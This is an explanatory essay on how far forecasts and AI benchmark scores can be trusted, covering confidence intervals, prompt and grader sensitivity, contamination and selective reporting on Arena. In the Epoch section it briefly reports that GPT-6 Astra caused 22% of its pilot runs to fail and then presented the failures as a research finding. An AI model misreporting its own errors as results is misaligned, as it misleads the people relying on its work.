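The score splits into parts that explain this order:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b)

where b is the share of all events that happened. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a stated probability and how often such events occurred. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and b. For the overconfident forecaster the sum is 0.15² − 0.30² + 0.25, or 0.1825. Overconfidence costs only 0.0225, much less than the 0.09 gained by sorting the events well.

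Readers can use a record like this to decide whether to trust a source and to adjust the confidence it reports. Anyone who knows the overconfident forecaster's history can read each "95%" as 80% and get forecasts as good as the calibrated ones.

### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. AI researchers did better in general but were far off on mathematics. In a December 2024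 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

So an excellent record in one field did not carry over to another. The leaders of AI companies, whom many people dismiss as salesmen, were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests correcting for this by expecting whatever they said would happen in six months to take six to eighteen months.

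Todd's own record shows how little five forecasts can establish. Three of the outcomes fell within his intervals. His other two forecasts, for scores on FrontierMath and on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, were far too low. He had expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. If these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would still get three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time. If they were 90% intervals, the chance would be 8%. Two of the three successes, on revenue and on METR's time horizon, were also provisional, because their deadlines were two months away.

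The five forecasts are not independent either. All of them depend on the pace of AI progress, and someone who misjudges that will miss several at once. Todd had also put the chance of AI solving a major open mathematical problem by December 2027 at 7%. That forecast alone contributes (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86, to a Brier score, against 0.25 for an answer of 50%. Still, a calibrated forecaster who gives 7% to fourteen unrelated events should expect one of them to happen. Todd's explanation is more useful than the score: early in 2025 he often split the difference between a faster recent trend and a slower old one, and the faster trend continued. (METR's extrapolation of its own time-horizon trend is a forecast too, which later models can confirm or refute.)

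### The bots that caught up

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a regular contest between AI forecasting bots and ten professional human forecasters. For a yes-or-no question it compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability/professionals' probability)

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 41% instead of 50%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average for each season:

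| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

By the end of 2025, the bots' developers had switched to newer models, so the bots' four-season record came from systems that no longer competed. Anyone who judged the bots by that record would have expected another heavy defeat.

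The summer result does not prove that the teams are equal. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a lead of roughly 6 points for either side. On individual scores, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. But de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents have also become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on a separate test, ForecastBench. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with a company that builds forecasting bots, had written that language models could not compete with the best people.

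The contest also provides good evidence for track records. Metaculus picks the ten bots for its team by their scores on questions that the professionals do not answer. In summer 2026 that team scored −0.26 on the questions the professionals did answer, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Choosing by record therefore raised the score by almost 12 points. It worked because the record was only weeks old and came from the same contest.

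### Test scores and real work

A test's track record is the hardest to compile because it requires a separate measure of how models perform in use. Epoch AI has tried to get such a measure by giving models tasks that its own staff do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes these tasks, which include designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and graders apply the same standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

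In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this does not mean the models did 65% of the job, since a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. A model would rarely have the chance to make that mistake on a conventional benchmark with an answer key.

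Epoch also publishes a capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 at 164. The two models also had equal scores on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the two that then led the index, and none met the standard for employees.

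A lead on the index therefore does not show that a model is ready to take over Epoch's work. With only six models, it is hard to establish even whether higher index scores go with better work, since a correlation of 0.8 between index and work scores would have a 95% interval from about zero to 0.98. The tasks also come from one small research institute, and they change. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Removing tasks that models can do makes the score a worse measure of how much work they can take over.

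Tests built to resemble paid work give different results. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from many occupations, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts, but Epoch AI points out that AI's economic effects remained muted. The Remote Labor Index measures whether a paying client would accept an agent's work on real freelance projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index was launched, and the best agent in the latest results, Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8%.

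In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained to show that AI could take over whole professions. Companies can take years to adopt a tool that already works, so small economic effects are weaker evidence against a test than they may seem. A direct trial like Epoch's avoids that delay.

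### Fourteen intervals out of twenty

An evaluator who publishes a 95% confidence interval makes a claim that can be checked against later results. Suppose an evaluator has published 20 such intervals, and another group has since repeated each evaluation with equal precision on fresh items. In 14 cases, the new score fell within the original interval. At first sight, the evaluator's 95% intervals were right only 70% of the time.

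That comparison is unfair, because the promise concerned the true value and the new score is only an estimate. If each score has a standard error of SE, the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × SE. The new score falls within the interval when the difference is smaller than 1.96 × SE, which equals 1.96/√2, or 1.39, standard errors of the difference. If the difference is normally distributed around zero, this happens about 83% of the time. An honest evaluator's intervals should therefore capture 16 or 17 of the 20 reruns, and would capture 14 or fewer about one time in ten.

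The count of 14 is uncertain too. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval from 48% to 85% for the long-run share of reruns that this evaluator's intervals would capture. If the reruns are as noisy as the originals really were, each possible share implies a certain quality of interval:

| Share of reruns captured | True error, as a multiple of the stated error | Share of intervals that contain the true value |
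|---|---|---|
| 83% | 1.0 | 95% |
| 70% | 1.3 | 86% |
| 48% | 2.2 | 64% |

All three rows are compatible with the record. The evaluator may be honest, or it may be understating its errors by more than half. Reliably telling 70% from 83% would take about 70 reruns, and few evaluators will have that many.

Readers can learn more from the same 20 reruns by looking at the size and direction of each gap. If every score has a standard error of 2 points, the average of 20 gaps has a standard error of only about 0.6. That average would usually reveal a source that consistently overstates its scores by 2 points, even though the count of hits would barely change. Twenty reruns are enough to detect this kind of bias, but too few to check whether the source's intervals have the right width.

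The 83% figure in this example assumes fresh items. When both parties use the same items, as with GPQA Diamond, their scores share the sampling error from the choice of questions and will agree more often than that. All eight published scores in Epoch's table are within 1.96 standard errors of Epoch's own scores. We would expect this even if the intervals were too narrow for a claim about science questions in general.

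### Selection, turnover and newcomers

Even a long record without errors covers only what the source chose to publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in the announcement of only one model. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities from one release to the next. Readers of the announcements therefore cannot use most of these benchmarks to compare developers, and more than a third do not even allow a comparison between two releases from the same developer.

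Selection of this kind can mislead even when every score is accurate. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its rival, the developer runs 20 unrelated benchmarks, and chance gives each measured difference a standard error of 2 points. If the developer reports only the five most favorable results, they will show an average lead of about 2.4 points. If the luck came from which items the benchmarks contain, a rerun on the same items will confirm all five results. The developer will then have a perfect record even though its claim to have the better model is false. Baack and colleagues studied only announcements, not the longer technical documents in which some developers also publish less flattering results.

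Outsiders also favor famous benchmarks and prominent models when they choose what to rerun, and developers know this. A developer's good record on GPQA Diamond, among the most widely used benchmarks in the announcements, may be weak evidence about its scores on a benchmark that nobody else runs. Nearly all the combinations of model and benchmark that Reuel and colleagues surveyed had no score reported by a second party.

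Records also lose value as staff leave, harnesses change and new models replace old ones. OpenAI's record includes both the o3 preview and a GPT-5 score that Epoch reproduced to within about a point. The two cases differ in the model, the benchmark and whether outsiders could use the model at the time of the claim, so averaging them would make little sense. A record is most useful when it covers claims of the same kind, such as a developer's previews of unreleased models, but narrowing a short record to such claims leaves even fewer cases to judge by.

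Readers who trust only established names will overlook good work from new groups, which have no track record. Under the partial pooling formula, a source without a record gets the average for its type, and its own results count for more as they accumulate. Suppose developers overstate their scores by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between developers and 3 points of noise in any single rerun. If the first rerun of a new developer's score comes out 10 points below the reported score, the formula gives that result a weight of 4/(4 + 9), or 0.31, and puts the developer's habitual overstatement at about 3.8 points. After ten reruns with the same average gap, the weight would be 0.82 and the estimate 8.3 points. A new group need not wait years for those reruns, since it can invite outsiders to examine its work from the start. Anthropic, an established developer, has invited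 METR to examine its work.

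## Errors that the interval does not cover

Outsiders who rerun an evaluation often get a score well outside the original interval, even when the arithmetic is correct. The interval covers random error, the part of the error that would change if the evaluator drew new items or ran new trials. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so their effect shrinks as the number of items grows. Systematic error pushes every result in the same direction, and adding items does not reduce it. How useful an interval is therefore depends on how much of the total error is random.

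Suppose a model would answer 70% of new questions correctly, but it saw a tenth of a benchmark's items during training and gets all of those right. Its expected score is 10% + 0.9 × 70%, or 73%. The size of the benchmark determines how often the evaluator's 95% interval contains the true 70%:

| Items | Width of the interval | Intervals that contain 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.7 points | 90% |
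| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | 43% |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | almost none |

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern using real answers from Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes. One language model judged the answers using one prompt, and the target was the average verdict of three judges using five prompts each. The 95% intervals had reasonable coverage at 100 comparisons but only 78% at 2,000, because with more data each interval narrowed around that one judge's verdict rather than the average.

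Whether an error is random or systematic depends partly on what the evaluator varies. Using the same prompt for every item affects the whole score, but an evaluator who tries ten prompts can include the spread of the ten scores in the interval.

### Prompt wording

The largest reported effects of prompt changes come from older models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting changes moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median spread was 6.4 points. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of up to 30 points from changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt.

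Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, altering the questions in ways that left the correct answers unchanged. For each type of alteration, they recorded the drop in accuracy under the most harmful version, in percentage points:

| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 |
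| Special characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

A typical alteration would do less harm than these worst cases. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. A single alteration changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, but even a small change in scores can reorder models that are nearly tied. Romanou and colleagues also attribute up to half of the variance in a model's results to the alterations, but they ran each version only once, so that share includes ordinary randomness in the answers.

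Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report a much wider range in *The Wording Effect*. They reworded 1,500 problems about 20 times each and gave them to eight open models. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K as originally worded. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each wording would solve the original and all 20 variations for only 34% of problems, yet it would average 95% on any one version of the test. The experiment shows that individual answers can easily change with the wording, but Phi-4 would not have scored 38% on another version of GSM8K.

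Many of the largest swings in scores come from how harnesses read answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave Gemma-2 a science test with 12 prompt templates. When the harness scored the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the written replies, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Individual answers still changed. On 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, human graders gave Gemma-2's replies the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 52% of the questions, but the gains and losses largely cancelled in the average.

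Messing's results on MMLU are consistent with this. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% over four wordings of the prompt. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran on until the harness cut them off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from about 3% to 70%. For many recent models, a sensible rewording probably moves the average score by only a point or two, provided the grader can read the replies. Even a shift that small is larger than the interval covers on a benchmark the size of MMLU, about 0.6 points to either side.

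### Harnesses, scaffolds and effort settings

Batzner and colleagues cite two MMLU scores from 2023 for LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, which come from different harnesses. With about 14,000 questions, each score has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.8 points. The scores differ by 14.9 points, many times the width of either interval, so a reader who saw only one score and its interval would have had no warning of the difference.

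Grading errors don't always cancel out when two models are tested with the same harness. In April 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A", which its software had been marking as wrong. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the change raised Llama 4 Scout's score on the firm's index from 36 to 43, but Llama 4 Maverick's only from 49 to 50. The gap between the two models shrank from 13 points to 7.

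When a model is tested as an agent, the choice of scaffold is another source of error. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 trials on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which 17 models worked with six scaffolds. Some models work better with particular scaffolds, and the match between model and scaffold typically moved a score by about 3.5 points. The leaderboard's intervals include only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models that are adjacent in the ranking. Once the intervals also include the variation from the choice of tasks and scaffold, they overlap for all 16 pairs.

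Developers can also choose a set-up that favors their own model. Reiter (2025) describes a rerun of SWE-bench Verified in which OpenAI's o1 scored much lower than OpenAI had reported. Reiter attributes the gap to changes OpenAI made to the test, which might be justified but ruled out comparison with other systems. Effort settings can have a similar effect, and probably did for o3 on FrontierMath.

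### Automated graders

When a language model grades the answers, the choice of grader can be the largest source of error. Messing had three models judge 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges, including disagreements over particular responses and differences in how their scores changed with the prompt, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%.

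Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculated how reliably a single judge can rank systems when the number of items is unlimited:

highest possible reliability = σ²_S/(σ²_S + σ²_SJ)

Here σ²_S is the variance between systems that persists across judges, and σ²_SJ is the variance from particular judges favoring particular systems. The number of items does not appear in this formula, nor does it affect the scaffold term in Hardy and colleagues' formula for agents. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the highest possible reliability was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges. Anand had deliberately included a weak judge, and the figure rose to 0.80 when the panel was limited to the six current models.

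With the nine-judge panel, the smallest difference that a single judge could reliably detect, even with unlimited items, was 0.40 to 1.09 points on a 0-to-5 scale, depending on the benchmark. Anand collected 60 improvements from published papers, and their median was 0.28 points. Many of those improvements might disappear with a different judge, although each could be real when measured with the original judge.

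Asking the judge which of two answers is better nearly removes this problem. The highest possible reliability rose to 0.986, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. An evaluator can cancel that bias by presenting every pair in both orders.

Hand-written grading rules also produce errors. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, one of its leaderboards used simple rules to detect when an agent's commands failed. The rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors. In October 2026, Arena replaced them with a language model, which introduces the problems with model judges described above.

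### Answer keys and contamination

If 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. Each model loses roughly the same share of its correct answers, so the ranking usually stays the same, but the score understates every model's ability. A model that scored well above 95% would have to match errors in the key, which would suggest that it was trained on the key.

Contamination can only be estimated roughly. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) discusses an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4o identified the culprit in 84% of published detective stories. Changing the characters' names or the story's theme lowered the score by about 1–3%. That drop is a minimum estimate of the effect of contamination, because a model may still recognize a plot with new names.

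*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models on six benchmarks and found that most scored lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals. The models may have memorized the original wording, though paraphrasing can also make a question less clear. The drop tended to be larger on older benchmarks, which have had more time to end up in training data, but with only six benchmarks this trend was not statistically significant.

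### How Arena turns votes into scores

The best-documented dispute over selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now simply Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each AI model a score R such that

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

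A lead of 100 points implies a 64% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 17 points a 52% chance. The fitting software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than one over a weak opponent. LMArena originally calculated its intervals with the bootstrap but now uses a formula. It reweights the votes because some models appear more often than others. An optional "style control" adjusts for the length and formatting of replies.

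Arena also publishes a range of possible ranks for each model. The range works like the confidence sets for the MMLU ranking, except that Arena counts one model as better than another only if their intervals do not overlap. Arena will therefore often treat two models as tied when a direct test would find a difference between them.

### The best of 27

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and publishes scores only for models that become available to the public. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from about 2 million votes on 243 models. They identified 27 private variants from Meta on Arena in March 2025, shortly before the company released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a rival developer.

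A developer who tests many variants and publishes the best score is partly selecting for luck. Suppose K variants are equally good and their scores differ only because of random error. The printed interval has the same width whether K is 1 or 50:

| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | Intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 93% |
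| 10 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.2 | 28% |

The third column uses the fact that the best score's interval lies entirely above the true value if any variant scores more than 1.96 standard errors too high. Each variant has a 97.5% chance of avoiding this, so the chance that all 27 avoid it is 0.975^27, or about 0.50.

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain in Arena points from testing several variants, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the result depends on a spread between variants that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. LMArena's simulation gave a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes. Messing estimates a gain from 27 variants of 45 points when models have a median of 163 votes, but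 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median when models enter the leaderboard. The second estimate is close to LMArena's, so luck alone probably added about 10 points for a developer with 27 variants.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals, about ±20 points each, overlapped. That is correct, but a developer who could choose between the two scores would publish the higher one.

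Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the stronger point that variants can differ in quality, and that helping a developer find the best one is part of a benchmark's job. This is fair if the developer releases the winning variant and Arena's voters want the same things as the developer's customers. But the voters' tastes may be particular. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a language model, so, as Arena notes, the result does not show how much the live leaderboard would change.

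### Llama 4

Meta said at launch that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on Arena's leaderboard, according to the announcement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). That version ranked second, and the downloadable version ranked 32nd. The Decoder reports that the experimental version wrote longer replies with more formatting and emoticons, and that it fell to fifth place under style control. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental model to suit human preferences. Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reports.

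A 10-point gain from luck can explain a fall of 30 places only if the models in between are almost tied, and The Decoder does describe many of the differences as marginal. The larger fault was that the score was for a model that customers could not get. More votes would have made the score more precise without correcting that fault.

Arena has since tightened its rules. LMArena's 2025 *Leaderboard Policy* marked a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and removed the label after 2,000 fresh votes. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, treats the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Fresh votes reduce the bias because the developer has already chosen the variant and can't select for luck again. But if the earlier votes still count, adding 2,000 fresh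 votes to 3,000 old ones leaves about 60% of the original bias.

Developers may still test several variants and keep the scores of the rejected ones private. Willison objects that this encourages gaming and hides how the developer's other attempts performed. Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every score and allowing perhaps three private variants at a time. The table above supports that limit, since choosing the best of three lowers coverage only from 95% to 93%. Publishing the number of variants would also let readers correct for the selection.

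### Bringing more errors into the interval

Evaluators can include the effects of prompts and graders by varying both. In simplified form, Messing's standard error is

standard error = √(σ²_items/N + σ²_prompts/V + σ²_judges/M)

for N items, V prompts and M judges. On AILuminate, Messing projects that three prompts and three judges would cut this error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single prompt and judge. Using five prompts and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much and gain only another 5%.

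Three judges give only a rough estimate of the spread, however. If most of the error comes from differences between judges, a 95% interval from three judges should extend about 4.3 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. The judges should also come from different developers, because a panel from one developer would make the spread look too small. Anand found that models from different families disagreed about twice as much as models from the same family. Even with a varied panel, comparing the judges cannot reveal a bias they all share, such as a preference for long answers.

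To detect a shared bias, an evaluator can check a sample of the verdicts by hand and correct the score. If the grader accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, then

true accuracy = (observed score − b)/(a − b)

If a grader accepts 95% of right answers (a) and 10% of wrong ones (b), a model that is right 70% of the time scores 69.5%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86.5%. The first score is almost correct by coincidence, but the gap between the models shrinks from 20 points to 17. If the evaluator estimates a and b from 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the standard error of the weaker model's corrected score on a 1,000-item test is 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the uncorrected score. The corrected interval is wider because it includes the uncertainty about the grader. Since graders favor some systems over others, the evaluator should check the grader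 separately on each model's answers.

Preregistration limits selective reporting by having evaluators publish the model version, prompt, scaffold and list of benchmarks before the test. Messing cites a study of research that used language models to label data. It found that a dishonest analyst could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects by choosing the model and prompt. Preregistration prevents that choice from depending on the results, but it doesn't help if the announced prompt suits one model unusually well.

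For choices such as temperature or reasoning effort, an evaluator can report the lowest and highest scores across all the set-ups a reasonable person might use. Messing recommends showing this sensitivity beside the main estimate, because deliberately chosen settings are not random draws from a population. The range has no confidence level, such as 95%, and it can only widen as the evaluator tries more set-ups, so readers need a list of the set-ups tried. *EvalSafetyGap* suggests disclosing at least the exact prompt template, the decoding settings, the policy on item order, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining them.

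### Comparing models with five people

Leelawat and Griffin's benchmark shows how far an interval can be extended. They adapted the detective game Watson & Holmes into 11 cases with 37 open-ended questions. Models and human players visited locations in any order and updated their answers as they found new clues. An automated grader, which Leelawat and Griffin checked against human assessors, scored each answer on a four-point scale. Over nine months of 2025, the models rose from the bottom quarter of the human range to roughly the top 5%.

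That comparison depends on the people as well as the model, and only five people took part. If a model outscored all five, that result alone would show, with 95% confidence, only that it was better than about 55% of similar people. Leelawat and Griffin's measure of uncertainty therefore combines variation between a model's runs, between questions and between human players. An interval based on runs alone would have left out the uncertainty from having so few players.

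All five players were computer science undergraduates at University College London who had answered an advertisement that mentioned solving detective cases. Recruiting more players in the same way would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how lawyers, police officers or the general public would do. Contamination is probably not a serious problem here, because the publisher sells the cases only on paper. Leelawat and Griffin give reasons for this judgement but no calculation.

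### Errors that need words

An evaluator can include an error in an interval once they have varied its source or measured its size. They can sample different prompts, judges, scaffolds and human players, and check by hand how often a grader or an answer key is wrong. They can also calculate the effect of selective reporting if the developer discloses how many attempts it made. If it doesn't, they can only warn readers that the number of attempts is unknown.

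Weak construct validity, where a test does not measure the ability it is said to measure, is an even harder problem. Messing's example is a toxicity benchmark that leaves out coded hate speech. Adding more prompts, judges and items of the existing kinds would make the estimate more precise, but it would not show how a model handles coded hate speech. The evaluator can warn readers of this gap by writing beside the score that the test contains no coded hate speech. If the evaluator instead widened the interval by an arbitrary amount, readers would not know which kind of failure to worry about.

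## What readers take from intervals and charts

Readers can misunderstand an interval even when the evaluator has calculated it correctly and written the right warnings beside it. Participants in the experiments described here read about psychology studies, unemployment figures or an invented ice game, not AI scores. Readers of AI benchmark charts probably make the same kinds of mistake, since error bars look the same there as in other fields, but the mistakes may be more or less common.

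### One result in six formats

Suppose that model E answers 360 of 500 items correctly (72%) and model F answers 345 of the same items correctly (69%), with one trial per item. Both are right on 300 items and both are wrong on 95. E alone is right on 60, and F alone on 45. The correlation between their item scores is then 0.50, the middle of the range that Anthropic reports for leading models. An evaluator could publish this result in six ways:

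| Format | What the reader sees | What it invites readers to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | E 72%, F 69% | E is better |
| Bars of one standard error | E 70.0 to 74.0, F 66.9 to 71.1 | The true scores lie within these bars, and E is probably better |
| 95% bars | E 68.1 to 75.9, F 64.9 to 73.1 | The models are tied |
| Graded shading | Solid as in the 95% bars, fading out at 65.4 and 78.6 for E, 62.2 and 75.8 for F | The limits are soft, and the models are roughly tied |
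| Paired difference, 95% interval | E leads by 3.0 points, −1.0 to 7.0 | E may be well ahead, level or slightly behind |
| Chance that one model is better | 93% for E | E is almost certainly better, perhaps by a lot |

The standard errors are 2.01 points for E, 2.07 for F and 2.04 for the paired difference. The 93% comes from dividing the lead by its standard error, which gives 1.47, and finding the share of the normal distribution below that value. This calculation assumes every possible difference was equally plausible before the test.

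Only the interval for the paired difference and the 93% chance that E is better depend on the correlation. If the correlation were 0.3, the interval would run from −1.7 to 7.7 and the chance would be 89%. If it were 0.7, the interval would run from −0.1 to 6.1 and the chance would be 97%. A reader who has only the separate scores or bars cannot tell which case applies.

The evidence moderately favors E, but two common formats misrepresent how strong it is. *Visualizing uncertainty*, a textbook chapter on charts, observes that people tend to read a plotted point as the precise true value, so the bare scores make E's lead look certain. Adding 95% bars suggests a tie because the bars overlap.

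### Judging a difference from two bars

Even published scientists find error bars hard to compare. For *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues invited researchers who had published articles in psychology, behavioral neuroscience and medicine to a website that showed two means with error bars. Participants adjusted the figure until they judged the means to be just significantly different at the 5% level. Many of the 473 who responded had severe misconceptions about how the bars relate to significance, and they did not adequately distinguish 95% intervals from standard errors.

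The difference between two independent means reaches p = 0.05 when they are about 2.8 standard errors apart. At that distance, 95% bars still overlap but bars of one standard error do not. A reader who takes bars that just touch as the threshold for significance will therefore be too strict with 95% bars, where Arawjo puts the p-value at about 0.006, and too lenient with bars of one standard error, where it is about 0.16.

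Models on a benchmark usually answer the same items, however, which changes the second figure. By Wang's rule of thumb, the 5% threshold is then a lead of roughly two standard errors, the distance at which one-standard-error bars just touch. These bars capture the true value only about 68% of the time, so Arawjo is right that they understate the uncertainty in each score. But they are often better than 95% bars for comparing two models on shared items. Few readers could know this, especially when the bars are unlabeled.

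Belia's respondents also failed to appreciate that it matters whether the two means are independent or come from the same subjects. The same issue arises when models are scored on the same benchmark items, and no rule about overlapping intervals can resolve it without the correlation between the scores. In *Inference by Eye*, Cumming and Finch (2005) advise readers to look for bars that relate directly to the effect of interest. For E and F, that means one bar for the difference, with a line at zero.

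In a single comparison, two ordinary 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap do indicate a significant difference. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a recent review by Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), goes too far in listing this belief among common misconceptions. Its warning against the belief is sound for bars of one standard error and for leaderboards with many comparisons.

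### What people think "95%" means

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave a paper questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers in the Netherlands. The first-year students had not yet studied statistical inference. In the questionnaire, a fictional professor reports a 95% confidence interval for a mean that runs from 0.1 to 0.4. Participants had to mark six statements as true or false, and all six were false by the strict definition. The table paraphrases them and gives the share of each group that marked them as true:

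| Statement | First-year students | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability that the true mean exceeds 0 is at least 95% | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The true mean has less than a 5% chance of being 0 | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The hypothesis of a zero mean is likely to be wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
| The true mean has a 95% chance of being in the reported interval | 58% | 50% | 59% |
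| One can be 95% confident that the reported interval contains the true mean | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| In repeated experiments, the true mean falls in this same interval 95% of the time | 66% | 79% | 58% |

Researchers accepted an average of 3.45 of the six false statements, and first-year students accepted 3.51. Only three of the 118 researchers with complete answers rejected all six, and researchers who rated their statistical experience more highly did no better.

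The psychologists Miller and Ulrich objected that some of the statements are true under other common meanings of "probability". In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015), Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues replied that the problem is more than wording. With small samples, unusually wide intervals contain the true mean more than 95% of the time, and unusually narrow ones less often. Once someone has seen an interval's width, 95% may therefore not be the right probability for that interval. Morey and colleagues also found no sign in the data that participants had Miller and Ulrich's meanings in mind.

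A more damaging criticism is that participants may have been guessing. The questionnaire had no "don't know" option and no true statements. Participants who tossed a coin for every answer would accept three of the six statements on average, and 1.6% of them would reject all six. The first-year students accepted 3.5 on average, and 1.8% rejected all six. Lytsy and colleagues describe a Spanish replication that added two statements the researchers considered correct, though one is disputed. First-year students there accepted the added statements about as often as the original six, as they would if they were guessing. The Dutch researchers were probably not all guessing, since 86% accepted one statement and only 38% another. But their average of 3.45 accepted statements does not show how many of them held a firm false belief.

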